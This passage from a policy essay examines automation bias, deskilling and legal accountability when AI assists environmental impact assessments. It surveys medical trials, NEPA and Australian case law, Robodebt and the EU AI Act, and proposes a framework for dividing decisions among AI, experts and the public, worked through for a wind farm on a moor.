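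*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy score averaged from the output of three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

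This is encouraging, but LLMs may find a mistake that a researcher has planted more easily than one they would all make. For example, if none of the three models has information about the north ditch, the light will still be green.

In the British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues describe, volunteers leave recorders outdoors, software identifies the species in each recording, and ecologists review the uncertain identifications, especially those of rare species. The survey sets its thresholds to catch as many bats as possible and relies on the experts to remove false detections. Bats that would probably have been missed are therefore flagged for a person to check. Mistakes the software makes with high confidence could still escape review, so it would be worth checking a random sample of the confident identifications too.

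In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working without AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
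| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. Radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, and GPT-4 itself was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant among the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format, and a radiologist might have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses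 alone.

In this experiment, people agreed most with wrong answers when they were shown the list of five. This is a reason for caution in environmental assessment, because a table of options looks balanced and seems to encourage independent judgment. An explanation is probably most useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the page that contains a figure.

**Time set aside.** Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when tasks compete, which implies that a reviewer with one task would do better. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found some direct evidence for this among laypeople. When they gave people more time on cases where an AI had low confidence, and explained why, the people and the AI together performed better on cases the AI got wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether an extra day helps an official with a 2,000-page report, but she would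 need that day to use most of the other remedies.

### When junior staff only check text

A good reviewer knows from measuring peat in the field that a depth of nine metres is odd. Junior consultants have usually gained such knowledge by doing surveys and writing the dull chapters. Some of the specialists in Bond and Dusík's survey feared that junior staff would have fewer opportunities and weaker analytical skills once AI did that writing. Others expected AI to help newcomers by explaining unfamiliar methods and giving them consistent examples. These are opinions, and no study appears to have followed junior assessors over several years.

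Medicine offers some evidence that even experienced people can lose a skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of patients before the change and 22 per cent afterwards. This fall appeared within a few months, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at the centres may explain part of it.

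The design of the tool seems to matter for beginners. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. School mathematics is very different from peat surveying, but a consultancy could apply the same idea by having software comment on a junior's draft instead of writing it.

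A loss of skill would also weaken the reviews that are supposed to make AI safe. In the example with an error rate of 5 per cent and w at 1 per cent, a fall in the catch rate from 30 to 20 per cent raises the final error rate from 4.45 to 4.95 per cent, which removes almost all the benefit of review. A firm might not notice for years, because the senior staff who learned to do the work without AI would still be there.

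Returning control to the operator from time to time may partly address complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists it among the established ways to prevent the problem. A consultancy could have each junior ecologist write one chapter in five from the field records, without AI, and then compare it with an AI draft of the same chapter. The ecologist would keep practising the work, and the firm would get a blind second assessment.

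## Legal and professional responsibility for the decision

An ecologist who reviews an AI's work well may still have no power to approve a wind farm. Planning and environmental laws give that power to a named body, such as a council, a minister or a federal agency. The body can take advice from anyone and use almost any tool, but it must consider the evidence itself, give reasons and answer for them if somebody challenges the decision.

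### What a decision-maker has to do itself

In the 1960s an English company, H. Lavender & Son, applied to dig gravel on farmland. The decision belonged to the housing minister, whose policy was to allow digging on such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused permission. In 1970 the High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. He could have given the colleague's advice great weight if he had also weighed the case for digging the gravel. A council that automatically refused every project its software graded as harmful would probably be making the same mistake.

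American courts take a similar position. In 1936, in a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though it allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. An official must therefore consider the evidence, but outsiders can rarely ask whether she did and have to judge from the written record.

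The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment requires the developer to have competent experts prepare the report. The authority must have, or have access to, enough expertise to examine the report, and must reach a "reasoned conclusion" on the project's significant effects. The United Kingdom kept these duties when it left the Union. A planning office could use an LLM to help it read a 2,000-page report, but if nobody there could tell whether the LLM was right, the office would have trouble showing that it had the required expertise.

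Somebody has to answer for each decision, which is one reason for lawmakers not to give it to whoever predicts effects most accurately. Villagers who lose the chapel walk can vote against the councillors who approved the plan, question them at a meeting or take the council to court. They can do none of this to software, and AI companies' terms of use usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy.

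Another reason concerns whose values the decision expresses. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, examines when a decision clearly reflects what the decision-maker values. Its example is Susan, a recruiter choosing among many applicants for one job. She wants a diverse workforce, but sometimes puts team spirit or a specialist skill first. If software ranked the applicants by priorities she didn't know, signing off the final choice would show little about her own judgment. The same is true of an official who signs off a grade of "minor" without knowing what the software compared the loss with.

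### The "hard look" in American law

NEPA's text identifies who is responsible, since its central duty is to prepare "a detailed statement by the responsible official" (Smith, 2025, *AI and NEPA*). This duty meant little at first. The Act gives citizens no express right to sue, and some historians say early reviews typically ran to fewer than ten pages (Dobkin, 2025, *NEPA Narrowed*).

That changed in 1971, when a federal appeals court held that people could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had environmental reports accompany each nuclear power plant application, but its hearing boards had to consider them only if somebody raised the subject. Judge Skelly Wright rejected this arrangement because it let officials pass the reports along unopened. An agency that published an AI-written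 chapter nobody had read would be doing much the same thing.

Courts came to call the agency's duty a "hard look". The agency must gather the relevant facts, examine the likely effects and the reasonable alternatives, and explain how the evidence supports its choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court generally reviews the agency's administrative record, meaning the documents behind the decision, and asks whether the analysis was unreasonable or unsupported. It does not repeat the assessment. Challengers often argue that the agency misjudged the significance of an effect or ignored relevant comments. The agency can't defend the decision with reasons it thinks of later. If its software had discarded the farmer's letter about the north ditch as a duplicate, the record would contain the letter but no answer to it.

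### What *Seven County* changed

Courts review an agency's work less closely when they trust the agency more. The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the statement and the approval because it found that the Board had not adequately examined the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other.

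All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that NEPA did not require the Board to study other projects that were separate in time or place from the railway. He also told courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and depth of their reviews, as long as their choices are reasonable. He added that a gap in the statement does not necessarily require a court to overturn an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project had it filled the gap. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board had no authority to reject the railway because of what others would do with the oil.

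The ruling makes some AI mistakes less likely to get an approval overturned in court. An invented reference in a chapter on noise would embarrass the agency, but a judge could well find that it made no difference to the approval. The people affected have a reason to look for errors before the decision, because a lawsuit afterwards is now less likely to help them.

Deference still has limits. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* reports a later ruling on a forestry project near Yellowstone National Park. The Forest Service had put off deciding where the work would take place. The court cancelled the approvals, partly because an agency has not taken a hard look at a project's effects if it omits the spatial details that determine them. An agency that published an AI draft full of generic language could lose in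 court for a similar reason.

How much a court defers to an agency also depends on whether the dispute is about facts or about the meaning of the law. Under the *Chevron* precedent, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges now interpret statutes for themselves. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats *Seven County* as an early sign of what will follow that change. A judge would probably defer to an agency that chose an avoidance rate of 98 per cent for a bird and explained why. But the agency could expect no deference on whether a chapter that no official understands can be part of a statement "by the responsible official", because that is a question about what NEPA means.

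### Whether the judgment is the agency's own

Courts defer to agencies largely because agencies have expertise that judges lack. This reason for deference is weaker when the expertise comes from outside the agency. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) discusses a climate rule for which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on outside scientists instead of its own staff, and argues that this raises questions about how much deference a court should give the final rule. If so, the same concern should apply at least as strongly when an analysis comes from an AI model whose workings nobody at the agency can explain.

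*Who Speaks for the Algorithm?*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI of a legal article with the same title, describes the article's three-part Attribution and Adoption Test. Under this test, a court would ask whether an analysis can be attributed to the agency before asking whether it is reliable. In one hypothetical example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission uses a contractor's machine-learning model to estimate greenhouse-gas emissions for a gas pipeline's impact statement.

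| Part of the test | What the agency has to show | How the pipeline agency could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional control and adoption | Its staff understood the analysis, chose to rely on it and will answer for it | It appoints an internal review team and formally adopts the results |
| Epistemic integrity | It knows where the data came from, whether the model suits the place, how the model works and how uncertain the results are | It documents the data, and named staff adjust the assumed rate of methane leaks |
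| Public traceability | It announced the use of AI in advance, labelled the results and answered comments about them | It discloses the model during scoping and replies to the public's questions |

If the agency kept no record of reviewing the model or its settings, the analysis would fail the test, and a court might send the statement back even if the emissions figure was correct. In a second example, EPA uses an AI-enhanced model of water quality in a river valley that is already heavily polluted. To pass the test, EPA adds residents' own measurements, makes cautious assumptions where local conditions call for them, names the responsible officials and explains the model's limits at bilingual workshops.

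The adjusted leak rate is the best evidence of human judgment in either example, because staff can't justify a different figure without understanding what it does. The same would be true of the avoidance rate for the curlews, since an official who can explain why she used 98 per cent has made a judgment. A signature under the finished chapter is much weaker evidence, because an agency could collect signatures, review logs and labels without anyone having thought about the model. People often accept wrong advice from software, so a court should ask for examples of what the reviewers changed.

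No court appears to have adopted the test, but American law may already contain much of it. Since 2023 NEPA has let the company behind a project prepare the impact statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. Congress wrote that rule for documents prepared by interested companies, and it works just as well when those companies use AI to draft them. The test mainly adds a duty to tell the public in advance, which gives residents time to find their own expert.

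Part of the article's argument is also out of date. It finds gaps in a White House memorandum on agencies' use of AI and in the NEPA regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. The government replaced the memorandum in April 2025. *NEPA Without CEQ* describes how an executive order of 20 January 2025 led to the removal of the regulations. Agencies now rely on the statute and their own procedures, so they share even less guidance on how an official should review AI-written text.

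### What American agencies use and what they plan

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. EPA's inventory for 2023 included software for sorking records and a proof of concept, built with the University of Chicago, for choosing which hazardous-waste sites to inspect. EPA reported that the predictions improved the identification of violations by 47 per cent. The tool is useful, and inspectors check its predictions when they visit the sites. It does not approve or refuse anything. An inventory can list prototypes alongside working systems, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much an agency relies on AI.

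Mondaq's *An assessment of EPA's progress in deploying artificial intelligence in regulatory decision-making* concludes that EPA's use of AI appears to lag behind its stated intentions, although the agency has applied it in some of its regulatory work. EPA is also only one of many agencies that NEPA affects. It comments on other agencies' impact statements, but the agency that approves a railway or a mine normally writes the statement and makes the decision.

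Other parts of the government are moving towards wider use of AI. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* describes an order by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that envisages more AI in the department's decisions, with safeguards such as a "human in the loop". The law firm warns that the documents behind a decision may contain errors and that a project's opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it in court. It advises companies to check that the agency documents and supervises its use of AI. In Congress, a bill by Representatives Scott Peters and Dusty Johnson, H.R. 4503, would have AI help draft impact statements under human oversight, according to Saul Ewing (2025). "Human oversight" in such a bill could mean that an expert rewrites the chapter or that an official skims it, and the results under the attribution test would be very different.

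### The trial proposed in Australia

Australia's main environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation (EPBC) Act, gives the federal environment minister wide discretion over projects that threaten protected species and places. In 2026 the Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby group, asked the government to fund a three-year, A$13 million trial of AI in approvals under the Act. Its *Minerals Week 2026* (2026) puts the average decision time for resources projects at 3.8 years in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2019, and attributes the delays to manual document reviews, inconsistent conditions and repeated requests for information.

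The trial would build four tools: one to coach applicants as they write their submissions, one to check a submission's quality before the applicant files it, one to combine and track geographic data, and one to compare risks. Amazon Web Services has agreed to help deliver the trial if the government approves it. The Minerals Council describes the tools as support for human decisions, and the first two carry little legal risk because the regulator still examines what the applicant submits. The risk-comparison tool is more sensitive because, if it sorts projects into high and low risk, it will influence which ones get a close look. The regulator would have to be able to explain and change the standard the tool uses, and the Minerals Council, which lobbies for the applicants, would be a poor choice to set it.

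The Australian Government's *Productivity Package* estimates that its reforms of the EPBC Act will save up to A$6.9 billion a year in regulatory costs. Treasurer Jim Chalmers argued, in Capital Brief's *Environmental reforms to get $500 million boost in bid to unlock housing*, that faster approvals would let projects start and people move into homes sooner. The savings estimate is for the legal reforms and does not measure what AI would contribute. The Minerals Council estimates the trial's long-term benefit at "up to $1 billion".

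Mallesons' *Australian federal budget 2026-27* lists A$105.9 million over four years to modernise environmental data and digital systems, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". This is about eight times the cost of the proposed trial, which is separate and which the government does not appear to have agreed to fund. Some of the money goes to a new national environmental regulator. EcoGeneration's *Budget backs faster project approvals* gives the regulator's scheduled start date as 1 July 2026. Allens' *Federal environmental reform* reports that the reforms are taking effect in stages, with one set of provisions in force since that date. Any tool built now will therefore have to follow rules that officials have only just begun to apply.

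AI may also save less time than its supporters hope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Can artificial intelligence improve planning* describes a tender by the state of New South Wales for software to check major applications before and after they are filed. Assessments there reportedly take 8.5 months on average, three of them with the government. If the software halved the government's share, an average assessment would still take seven months. Early checks might also shorten the applicant's share if they prevented incomplete submissions, and that possibility is the best argument for the two tools that the Minerals Council would give to applicants.

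### The comparison with Robodebt

Scientists who opposed the trial pointed to Robodebt, an earlier failure of automation in the Australian government. The scheme, which began in 2015, claimed back welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income from tax records, spread evenly over the year. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she correctly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights and hidden that income while on benefits. She would then have to prove that she owed nothing.

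In 2019 the government conceded in court, in a case over one woman's debt, that the method had no legal basis. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand, but the scheme went on for years because the government had removed most of the human checks and ignored warnings that it was unlawful.

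The Biodiversity Council, a group founded by 11 Australian universities, warns in *Robodebt for the environment* (2026) that AI could produce flawed environmental decisions that officials would then approve without scrutiny. Lis Ashby, who leads the council's policy work, argues that the EPBC Act is too vague for software to apply, since even human assessors struggle with its broad terms. The ecologist David Lindenmayer says that a third of Australia's threatened species have never been monitored. Human assessors fill such gaps by requesting unpublished data from experts. He also asks how AI would consult Aboriginal Elders about important cultural sites. Pearls and Irritations' *Robodebt for the environment?* (2026) adds that automation repeats at scale an error that a single assessor would make once.

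Comparing the trial to Robodebt is unfair in one respect, because Robodebt issued demands with almost no human involvement, whereas the Minerals Council proposes tools for officials who would still decide. The council of scientists does not oppose all such tools. One of its members, Hugh Possingham, would let AI write first drafts from standard material if a trained officer reviewed them thoroughly and made the scientific assessment. But he would rather spend the A$13 million on clearer rules and more assessors, and he considers the past 20 years of approvals unsuitable for training AI because the Act failed to protect the environment.

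A mistake in an environmental assessment can be harder to detect and reverse than a false debt notice. People who received a false notice knew about it and could complain, and the government could eventually repay them. Nobody is notified when a map wrongly shows that a site has no cockatoos, so someone has to discover the mistake and bring a case, possibly after the trees have been cleared.

Australian law also gives companies a reason to want a person to make the decision. In 2018 a federal court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest charges if he paid a lump sum. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to release him, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third thought this view didn't fit the way modern government works. Parliament can pass laws that treat a computer's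 output as an official's decision, and it often has. Without such a law, a mining company whose approval came from software might have no legal approval.

Australia has not settled how much automated decision-making it will allow. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, following a recommendation of the royal commission on Robodebt. The article also describes a tool that has classified elderly people's care needs since November 2025. Human assessors enter the data but cannot override the result, and the health department received 834 requests for internal review. When the article was published, the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house had not. A disability insurance bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations",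 including those that involve discretion.

Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese report from Australia, adds that the MP Kate Chaney introduced a broader bill in September 2026. The bill, which Parliament was still considering, would require agencies to tell people when an automated system made a decision about them, explain the grounds and guarantee a review. Such a notice would reach an applicant for a mine, but people living beside it would also need a right to be told.

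### Disclosure in British planning cases

The Planning Inspectorate decides planning appeals in England and examines applications for major infrastructure in England and Wales. In September 2024 it published guidance on the use of AI in evidence submitted to it. Under the guidance, anyone who uses AI to create or alter a document, image or data should say so, name the tool, give the source of the information it used and label the affected material. They should also say whether AI has added or removed anything in an image, and declare that they take responsibility for the content's factual accuracy.

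The rule on pictures is especially useful for wind farms. Developers usually submit photomontages showing how the turbines would look from nearby villages, and an image tool used to enhance the sky could also make the blades harder to see. An inspector who knows which parts the software changed can ask for the original photograph.

The guidance relies on people to declare their use of AI honestly. It does not ban AI or reject evidence because AI helped to produce it. A resident who used an LLM to write her objection can declare this and still have the inspector consider her point about the spring. The guidance applies equally to residents and developers, although a consultancy can keep records of its tools far more easily than a villager. It covers only what other people submit to the inspector. The older duties to consider the evidence and give reasons safeguard the inspector's own decision.

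### Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Australian care tool would not meet the requirement that a person be able to reverse its output.

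Environmental permitting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits. Software that grades the loss of a peatland is therefore generally not high-risk, unlike software that decides who receives welfare. Some environmental uses could qualify in other ways, for example if AI is a safety component in the supply of drinking water. The list also includes AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law. If villagers challenged a wind farm's permit in court, the judge's AI tool for analysing the case could be high-risk even though the authority's tool for analysing the wind farm was not.

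The European Commission can add uses to the list only if they fall within the eight areas and endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Harm to curlews alone would not be enough. Adding permitting would probably require new legislation, or an argument that it affects a right such as the Sami herders' right to practise their culture.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European planning authority that uses AI to assess a wind farm is therefore bound mainly by the EIA directive, which requires sufficient expertise and a reasoned conclusion. The authority can still apply Article 14 voluntarily, and the article's list of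 what an overseer must be able to do would make a good specification for buying software.

### What professional bodies ask of their members

Consultants' professional duties apply well before an official sees the assessment. In February 2025, the International Association for Impact Assessment published eight principles on the use of AI, including practitioners' responsibility for their work, disclosure of AI use and protection of vulnerable groups. Disclosure is the simplest to check, because a reader can see whether the report states where the consultant used AI. Responsibility means that a consultant whose report misidentifies a village's water source can't blame the software. Protecting vulnerable groups requires more than accuracy, since a chatbot that works perfectly may still exclude a herder who has no internet connection.

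The principles are voluntary. The association can encourage its members to follow them, but it does not license assessors, so a consultant who ignores them can keep working. Lawyers face stronger pressure. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited nonexistent judgments, and warned that lawyers who do this risk professional discipline and, in serious cases, contempt of court proceedings. There is often no comparable regulator to discipline an ecologist who cites a nonexistent bird survey.

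American practitioners have a stricter pledge. A conference presentation for the US National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) quotes the association's commitment to be "personally responsible for the validity of all data collected, analyses performed, or plans developed". Based on this commitment, the presentation sets a working rule that consultants should not use an AI output unless they can explain how it was generated, verify its sources independently and defend it in a public record. Read strictly, the first condition would rule out every LLM, since even the developers can't fully explain how a model produced a particular sentence. It would be more practical to have consultants explain which documents they supplied, what they asked for and what they changed.

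The presentation also classes drafting whole sections of a NEPA document and automating conclusions as frivolous uses of AI. It accepts AI for formatting, exploring data and, with review, summarising large datasets. This position conflicts with H.R. 4503 and with the approach of the government laboratory that tests drafting agents. The objection to AI drafting is strongest for sections on alternatives and significance, where the writing and the judgment are hard to separate. For a description of local air quality, a consultant who checks every figure against its source can honestly take responsibility for an AI draft, though the checking will take up some of the time she saved.

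A planning authority or development bank can act without waiting for the profession to enforce its own principles. It can make disclosure of AI use a condition of accepting a report, require the name of the person responsible for each chapter, and require consultants by contract to correct errors at their own expense, whether or not AI made them.

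## Criteria for assigning each decision to AI, experts or the public

A consultant who signs a chapter needs to know which of its judgments she may leave to software. Several groups have proposed dividing the work, some by assessment stage and others by type of problem or level of risk.

### What the existing proposals settle

A draft "demarcation statement" from the 2025 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) divides tasks between people and AI stage by stage. A consultancy could adopt such a division without further analysis because everyone in the field knows the stages, but a single stage can contain very different decisions. Judging significance, for example, includes comparing predicted noise with a legal limit, which software can do, and grading the loss of the chapel walk, which depends on what people value. One rule for the whole stage would restrict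 AI too much in the noise comparison or too little in grading the loss of the walk.

Pérez-Ortiz starts from the type of problem. Her grid, adapted from the policy scholars Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe, classes problems as tame, knowledge-deficient, value-contested or wicked, depending on whether people understand how the system works and whether they agree on objectives and trade-offs. Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration is knowledge-deficient, because most people want the reef to recover but nobody knows how its species will react. Cameras that help rangers catch poachers are value-contested, because they work as intended but also film local people and can lead to prosecutions of those who hunt for food. She classes precision farming, in which software adjusts water and fertiliser to each crop's needs, as wicked. It looks tame because yields are easy to measure,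 but it may push out small farms, and farmers, ecologists and agricultural companies want different things from it.

The grid determines what kind of analysis a problem needs. Pérez-Ortiz also wants developers to identify the decision-makers and the affected communities before they build anything, but the grid's four classes don't establish which of these groups should decide. The grid also suits whole problems better than single decisions. For example, whether to build a wind farm on the moor is a wicked problem, but it includes tame ones such as measuring the peat there.

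In *Artificial Intelligence for ecosystem services science*, Carl, van 't Hoff and colleagues (2026) present AI4ESS, a framework they developed from two expert dialogues held under the Ecosystem Services Partnership, a research network. Its four dimensions are challenges, ethics, data and models, and opportunities, and it adds governance and the inclusion of different kinds of knowledge to earlier, more technical approaches. Its priorities are transparent data, explainable and open models, ethics guidelines that the community draws up, and cooperation between AI specialists and experts on ecosystems. These are sensible conditions for using AI at all, but a team that met all of them would still have to work out whether the council, the ecologist or the villagers should decide about the chapel walk.

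The most practical proposal is NetworkNature's *Responsible use of AI by nature-based solutions projects* (2025), a briefing for EU-funded projects. It sorts uses of AI into four levels and sets out the minimum controls for each and who must approve the use. Summarising public documents is low risk, and whoever owns the task can approve it. Classifying habitats is high risk and requires expert validation on local data and a way to correct mistakes. The briefing rules out letting AI make final decisions on its own.

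NetworkNature's levels usefully show who approves each task, but they group together tasks that need different checks. Habitat classification is at the same level as stakeholder profiling, although a surveyor can check a habitat classification by visiting the site. Letters about a planning application are often public, so a project team might treat an AI summary of them as low risk and miss a farmer's warning about a ditch that the summary left out. NetworkNature does separately warn against letting AI tools decide whose views count.

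In *Beyond the hype*, Schramm (2026) suggests that consultants ask whether a use of AI is necessary, proportional, transparent and reviewable. BIICL wants human assessors "in command", meaning they define an assessment's scope and criteria and can challenge the AI throughout, instead of only reviewing what it produces. Both proposals keep control with professionals, which is right for a bird count, but some decisions belong to people who are not professionals.

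### Six questions to ask about a decision

The following test combines these proposals with the evidence on mapping, valuation, review and law. It applies to one decision at a time. No authority has tried it on a real project.

| Question | An answer that favours AI | An answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the answer against an outcome? | A probe shows the depth of the peat in minutes | Nobody will know for 25 years whether the curlews have stayed |
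| Do affected people agree on what counts as good? | Everyone wants an accurate count of flights | Residents disagree about how many dead birds the electricity is worth |
| Does law or a right give the decision to a particular body or people? | The law does not specify who must count the birds | Only the council may approve the wind farm |
| Can people reverse an error, and who bears it? | The company corrects its own draft before publishing it | A village loses its spring |
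| Do the data cover this place and these people? | Surveyors tested the model on this moor | Hikers' photographs stand in for the villagers' attachment to the chapel |
| Can a reviewer detect an error in the time available? | Each figure comes with the page it was copied from | A 2,000-page report omits an effect |

A good test score does not prove that a model's answers match outcomes. Ammar and colleagues warn that a model may do well on old data because it was trained on them, and recommend testing it on data that appeared after its training.

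It matters who bears the consequences of an error, because the people who choose the software may not be the ones it harms. If a wrong figure delays a company's application, the delay costs the company money, and it can switch to better software. But if an error leads to the loss of a village's spring, the villagers lose their water even though they had no say in choosing the software. Pérez-Ortiz also points out that early decisions can limit later ones.

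An assessment may have plenty of data about a place but little about its people. Bond and Dusík report that AI systems often miss historical grievances, informal ways of governing and seasonal patterns in the affected communities. For example, a model could have excellent maps of a moor but no record that local graziers lost land to an earlier development.

Schramm says agencies already receive AI-generated documents with fabricated citations and generic text, though she names no project. An officer can detect a fabricated citation by looking it up, but an omitted effect is harder to detect because the document contains no claim about it to check.

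### Four arrangements

The first questions are whether the law assigns the decision to someone and whether the affected people agree on what they want, because the answers determine who should decide. If a statute names the council, the council makes the decision, whatever help it gets. Greater accuracy cannot settle what to do when affected people want different things. The other questions determine how much of the remaining work AI can safely do.

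| When to use it | Arrangement | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| People can check the answer soon, the data cover the place, and an error can still be corrected before it does lasting harm | AI with sample checks | Check a random sample, plus every case where an error would be costly |
| One of those conditions fails, but a reviewer would probably notice an error in time | AI advice with expert judgment | Compare the output with the evidence and decide whether to accept it |
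| A reviewer would probably miss an error | Expert judgment formed before any AI advice | Record an answer with reasons, then look at the AI's answer and explain any change |
| Affected people disagree about what is good, or hold a right to decide | A participatory process with AI in support | Discuss the options, with AI supplying calculations, translations and summaries |

Experts should form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer only when that answer could mislead them without their noticing, because doing so takes longer. AI advice is worth having only if the review removes more harm than it adds, which an authority can estimate with the review formula.

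When a decision combines a prediction with a judgment about what is acceptable, the two parts should be assigned separately. Some tasks don't need AI even if they pass every test. For example, a consultant who needs ten peat depths can get them faster with a probe than with a model. Pérez-Ortiz would compare an AI system with simple rules and with using no AI.

### The wind farm on the moor

The villagers consider the ruined chapel and its graves sacred. The test gives these results for seven decisions about the thirty turbines.

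| Decision | Arrangement | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the peat | AI with sample checks | The company's soil surveyor |
| Estimating bird collisions | Expert judgment formed before any AI advice | The ornithologist |
| Setting the acceptable number of collisions | A participatory process with AI in support | The council, within the law on protected species |
| Weighing carbon against grazing | A participatory process with AI in support | The graziers for their own rights, the council for the rest |
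| Summarising the comments | AI advice with expert judgment | The planning officer |
| Finding effects significant | Depends on the effect | The council |
| Approving the project | A participatory process with AI in support | The council |

Anyone with a probe can check the peat map, and nobody benefits from an honest mistake in it. If surveyors visit 60 randomly chosen squares and find the map right at 57, its accuracy on this moor is probably between 86 and 98 per cent. That is good enough for comparing layouts but not for choosing the exact position of a foundation, so surveyors should also probe every turbine base and the whole route of the access road. Correcting an error before construction takes a day's work, but nobody can quickly restore peat that a road has drained. The authority must still use the cut-off rule to choose the probability at which a square counts as peat.

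**Bird collisions.** Software can count flights in camera footage, and an ecologist can check a sample of the clips. The avoidance rate is much harder to check, even once the turbines are running. Suppose scavengers and long grass hide three-quarters of the dead birds. If four curlews die each year, searchers will find one a year on average, and none in 37 per cent of years. If two die each year, they will find one every two years on average. Suppose an ecologist then uses five years of searches to decide between these two death rates, choosing four a year if searchers found at least four birds and two a year if they found fewer. The ecologist would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

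A wrong avoidance rate can go uncorrected for years, and it looks as plausible as a correct one. The ornithologist should write down her own range for the rate, and the studies it comes from, before she sees the software's figure. If the two differ widely, the report should give both and show how many bird deaths each implies.

How many curlew deaths to accept is a value-contested question. Suppose the software calculates that the full wind farm would kill four curlews a year. Stopping the turbines at dawn and dusk in the breeding season would reduce deaths to two a year but lose 2 per cent of the electricity. Removing the eight turbines closest to the nests would reduce deaths to one a year but lose about a quarter of the electricity. Residents, graziers and a bird charity can debate these options, but the software has no basis for choosing among them.

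Asking affected people what they want can leave out the birds' interests. Pérez-Ortiz cites studies finding that only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life or the environment, and a participatory process could have the same gap. The law on protected species should therefore limit what the participants can agree to, and someone, such as the national nature agency, should represent the curlews. The council can then set the permitted number of bird deaths as a condition of approval and appoint someone independent of the company to count the dead birds.

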